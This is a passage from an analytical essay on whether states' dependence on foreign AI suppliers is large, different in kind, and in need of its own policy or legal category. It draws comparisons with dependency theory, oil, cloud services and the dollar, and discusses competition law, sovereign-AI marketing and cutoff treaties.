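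Latin American economists and sociologists developed a similar idea, dependency theory. In 1970 the Brazilian Theotonio dos Santos defined dependence as a situation in which the growth of one economy is conditioned by the growth of another that dominates it. He thought that a new form of dependence, based on technology, had appeared since the Second World War. Foreign companies held patents on the machinery that poor countries needed. Instead of selling it, they often charged royalties for its use or brought it in as part of their own investments. Dependency theory therefore dealt with rented technology more than fifty years before companies began renting out frontier AI models.

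These writers make it hard to claim that legal independence combined with practical dependence is new. But the foreign powers they described needed local workers. According to Yew and colleagues, European empires concentrated on controlling both natural resources and local labour. Because the empires relied on that labour, workers could put pressure on them by striking. In January 1950 Nkrumah called a general strike against British rule in the Gold Coast, now Ghana. The British jailed him, but his party won an election the following year and they released him to lead the government. A foreign power that ran the mines and railways with machines would have much less reason to fear a strike.

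Dependence did not always last. South Korea and Taiwan relied heavily on American markets and foreign technology, yet both became rich. They began with low-wage manufacturing, a route that Korinek and Stiglitz fear automation could close. AI could therefore make an old form of dependence harder to escape, which is a more modest claim than saying it creates a new one.

### What economic security and competition policy already do

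Governments can deal with risky suppliers without discussing sovereignty. Many hold emergency oil stocks and now screen foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and some keep certain suppliers out of telephone networks. Allas's approach of buying independence like insurance, one service at a time, fits easily with these policies.

Competition and data rules address dependence on a company. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a rival. European competition law can also force a dominant company to supply a product or service, but only in narrow circumstances. In a 1998 case about newspaper deliveries, the European Court of Justice held that the service must be indispensable, the refusal must be likely to eliminate competition, and the company must have no objective justification for refusing.

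An order from the company's own government would probably be such a justification. European regulators could fine Anthropic for overcharging customers or locking them in, but they could not make Anthropic or an American rival break American export law. Competition policy therefore limits the supplier's commercial power far better than the supplier state's political power.

Economic security policy deals mainly with things a state can count and store, such as fuel, medicines and chips. Few governments, if any, record how many people could still run the payroll or check a bridge design if the software stopped working. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, that number could matter as much as the size of an oil reserve. Governments could start recording it under existing policies.

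### Selling sovereignty

Yew and colleagues describe how technology companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, language models and AI factories (data centres for producing AI), an approach other scholars call "sovereignty-as-a-service". Yew and colleagues compare a 1942 map by the oil company Esso, which presented oil as the key to victory, with a 2024 map from an Nvidia investor presentation, which showed the company's sovereign AI projects around the world. According to the Nvidia map's caption, nations were recognising the need to produce AI with their own infrastructure.

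Much of that infrastructure would be Nvidia chips, whose export the US government can block. Yew and colleagues cite a warning that such projects let governments and companies advertise their independence while they still depend on American firms. They worry more that the sellers get to define sovereignty and will leave out any part they cannot sell.

Governments can also misuse the word "sovereignty". Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI can lead to protectionism and to public investment that nobody ends up using. It can also help authoritarian governments that want more control over their citizens. Several of the researchers work at the Brookings Institution, which receives funding from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and these companies could lose sales to national rivals. Brookings states that donations do not influence its findings. The warning is plausible in any case, because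 a minister who wants to protect a weak local company will find it more attractive to cite sovereignty than to call the help a subsidy.

None of this shows that the dependence is imaginary, just as governments' abuse of the phrase "national security" doesn't show that countries have no enemies. But it is a good reason to ask a seller of sovereign AI what would keep working, and for how long, if the seller and its government both withdrew. For example, a data centre in Frankfurt that checks its licence with a server in Virginia every morning could stop working within a day.

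### Testing the three claims

The leverage could reasonably be called large if losing the supplier for a year would reduce the user state's annual output by at least 3%, the scale of the 2009 recession, and the supplier state's by a much smaller share. Clancy and Naugle instead propose measuring the share of its AI computing power that a nation owns. This is easier to calculate but can mislead, because two countries that each own a tenth of the AI computing power they use would get the same score even if AI did 2% of the work in one and 30% in the other.

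Dependence on foreign AI should count as different in kind only if it has an effect that no amount of an older dependence would have produced. The best candidate is that foreigners could switch off the AI after it has left the country without people who can do the work instead. It isn't enough that the AI reaches every sector or that using it requires foreign permission, because Panama's dependence on the dollar had both features.

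This leverage needs its own category if governments would miss an important harm even when they applied existing rules well, and if somebody could use the new category to decide what to do about that harm.

| Claim | Oil | Cloud software | Reserve currency | AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes for big importers, but exporters lose much of their income too | Probably, in countries whose firms and ministries run on it | Yes, as Panama found | Not yet. Yes if it does 30% of the work and people are the only fallback |
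| Different in kind | No | No, since most users still know their jobs | No, for the same reason | Not yet. Arguably yes if it empties many occupations at once |
| Needs its own category | In policy, yes: importers created emergency stocks. In law, no | Mostly no, though foreign government orders remain a gap | Existing tools help, but a special law did not free firms from the dollar | In policy, yes if reliance grows. In law, the case is weak |

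Whether AI leverage is large depends mainly on how much work AI does. The earlier estimates of the loss ranged from 0.2% of a year's output, far below the threshold, to 18% for a country that has to rebuild its workforce. Losing oil supplies could do comparable damage, but most oil exporters badly need the money, whereas an AI company can sell its computing power to other customers.

AI seems to differ in kind from earlier machines if it replaces most office occupations at once, though this is harder to settle. Earlier machines also removed the people who could have replaced them, as automatic exchanges did with telephone operators, so a sceptic could reasonably call AI more of the same, spread over more occupations. But a country that has lost one occupation can retrain people from similar ones, using teachers who still know the work. If most office occupations disappeared together, few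 such people or teachers would be left, although no country is anywhere near that point.

The history of the reserve currency is a reason not to expect too much from a new legal category. In 2018 the United States restored sanctions on Iran and threatened foreign companies that traded there. An EU law, the blocking statute, forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. The statute did not provide another source of dollars.

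A legal category for AI leverage would have the same weakness, and it would be hard to define without condemning every country that sells something valuable. A policy category is easier to defend. "Energy security" gave ministries a reason to measure oil reserves and a rule about how large they should be, without changing anyone's legal sovereignty. A similar policy for machine labour could require essential services to keep a model they can run themselves, the chips to run it, and enough trained people to check its work.

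States could cover part of the remaining risk with ordinary treaties, like the one the United States and Nicaragua signed in 1956. The treaty would have to give the user state enough notice of a cutoff to recover from it. A country with its own chips might need three months to move its work to an open-weight model, and a supplier state could plausibly agree to that much notice, except in a security emergency. A country that had to train a new workforce would need several years' notice, which no supplier state is likely to promise.
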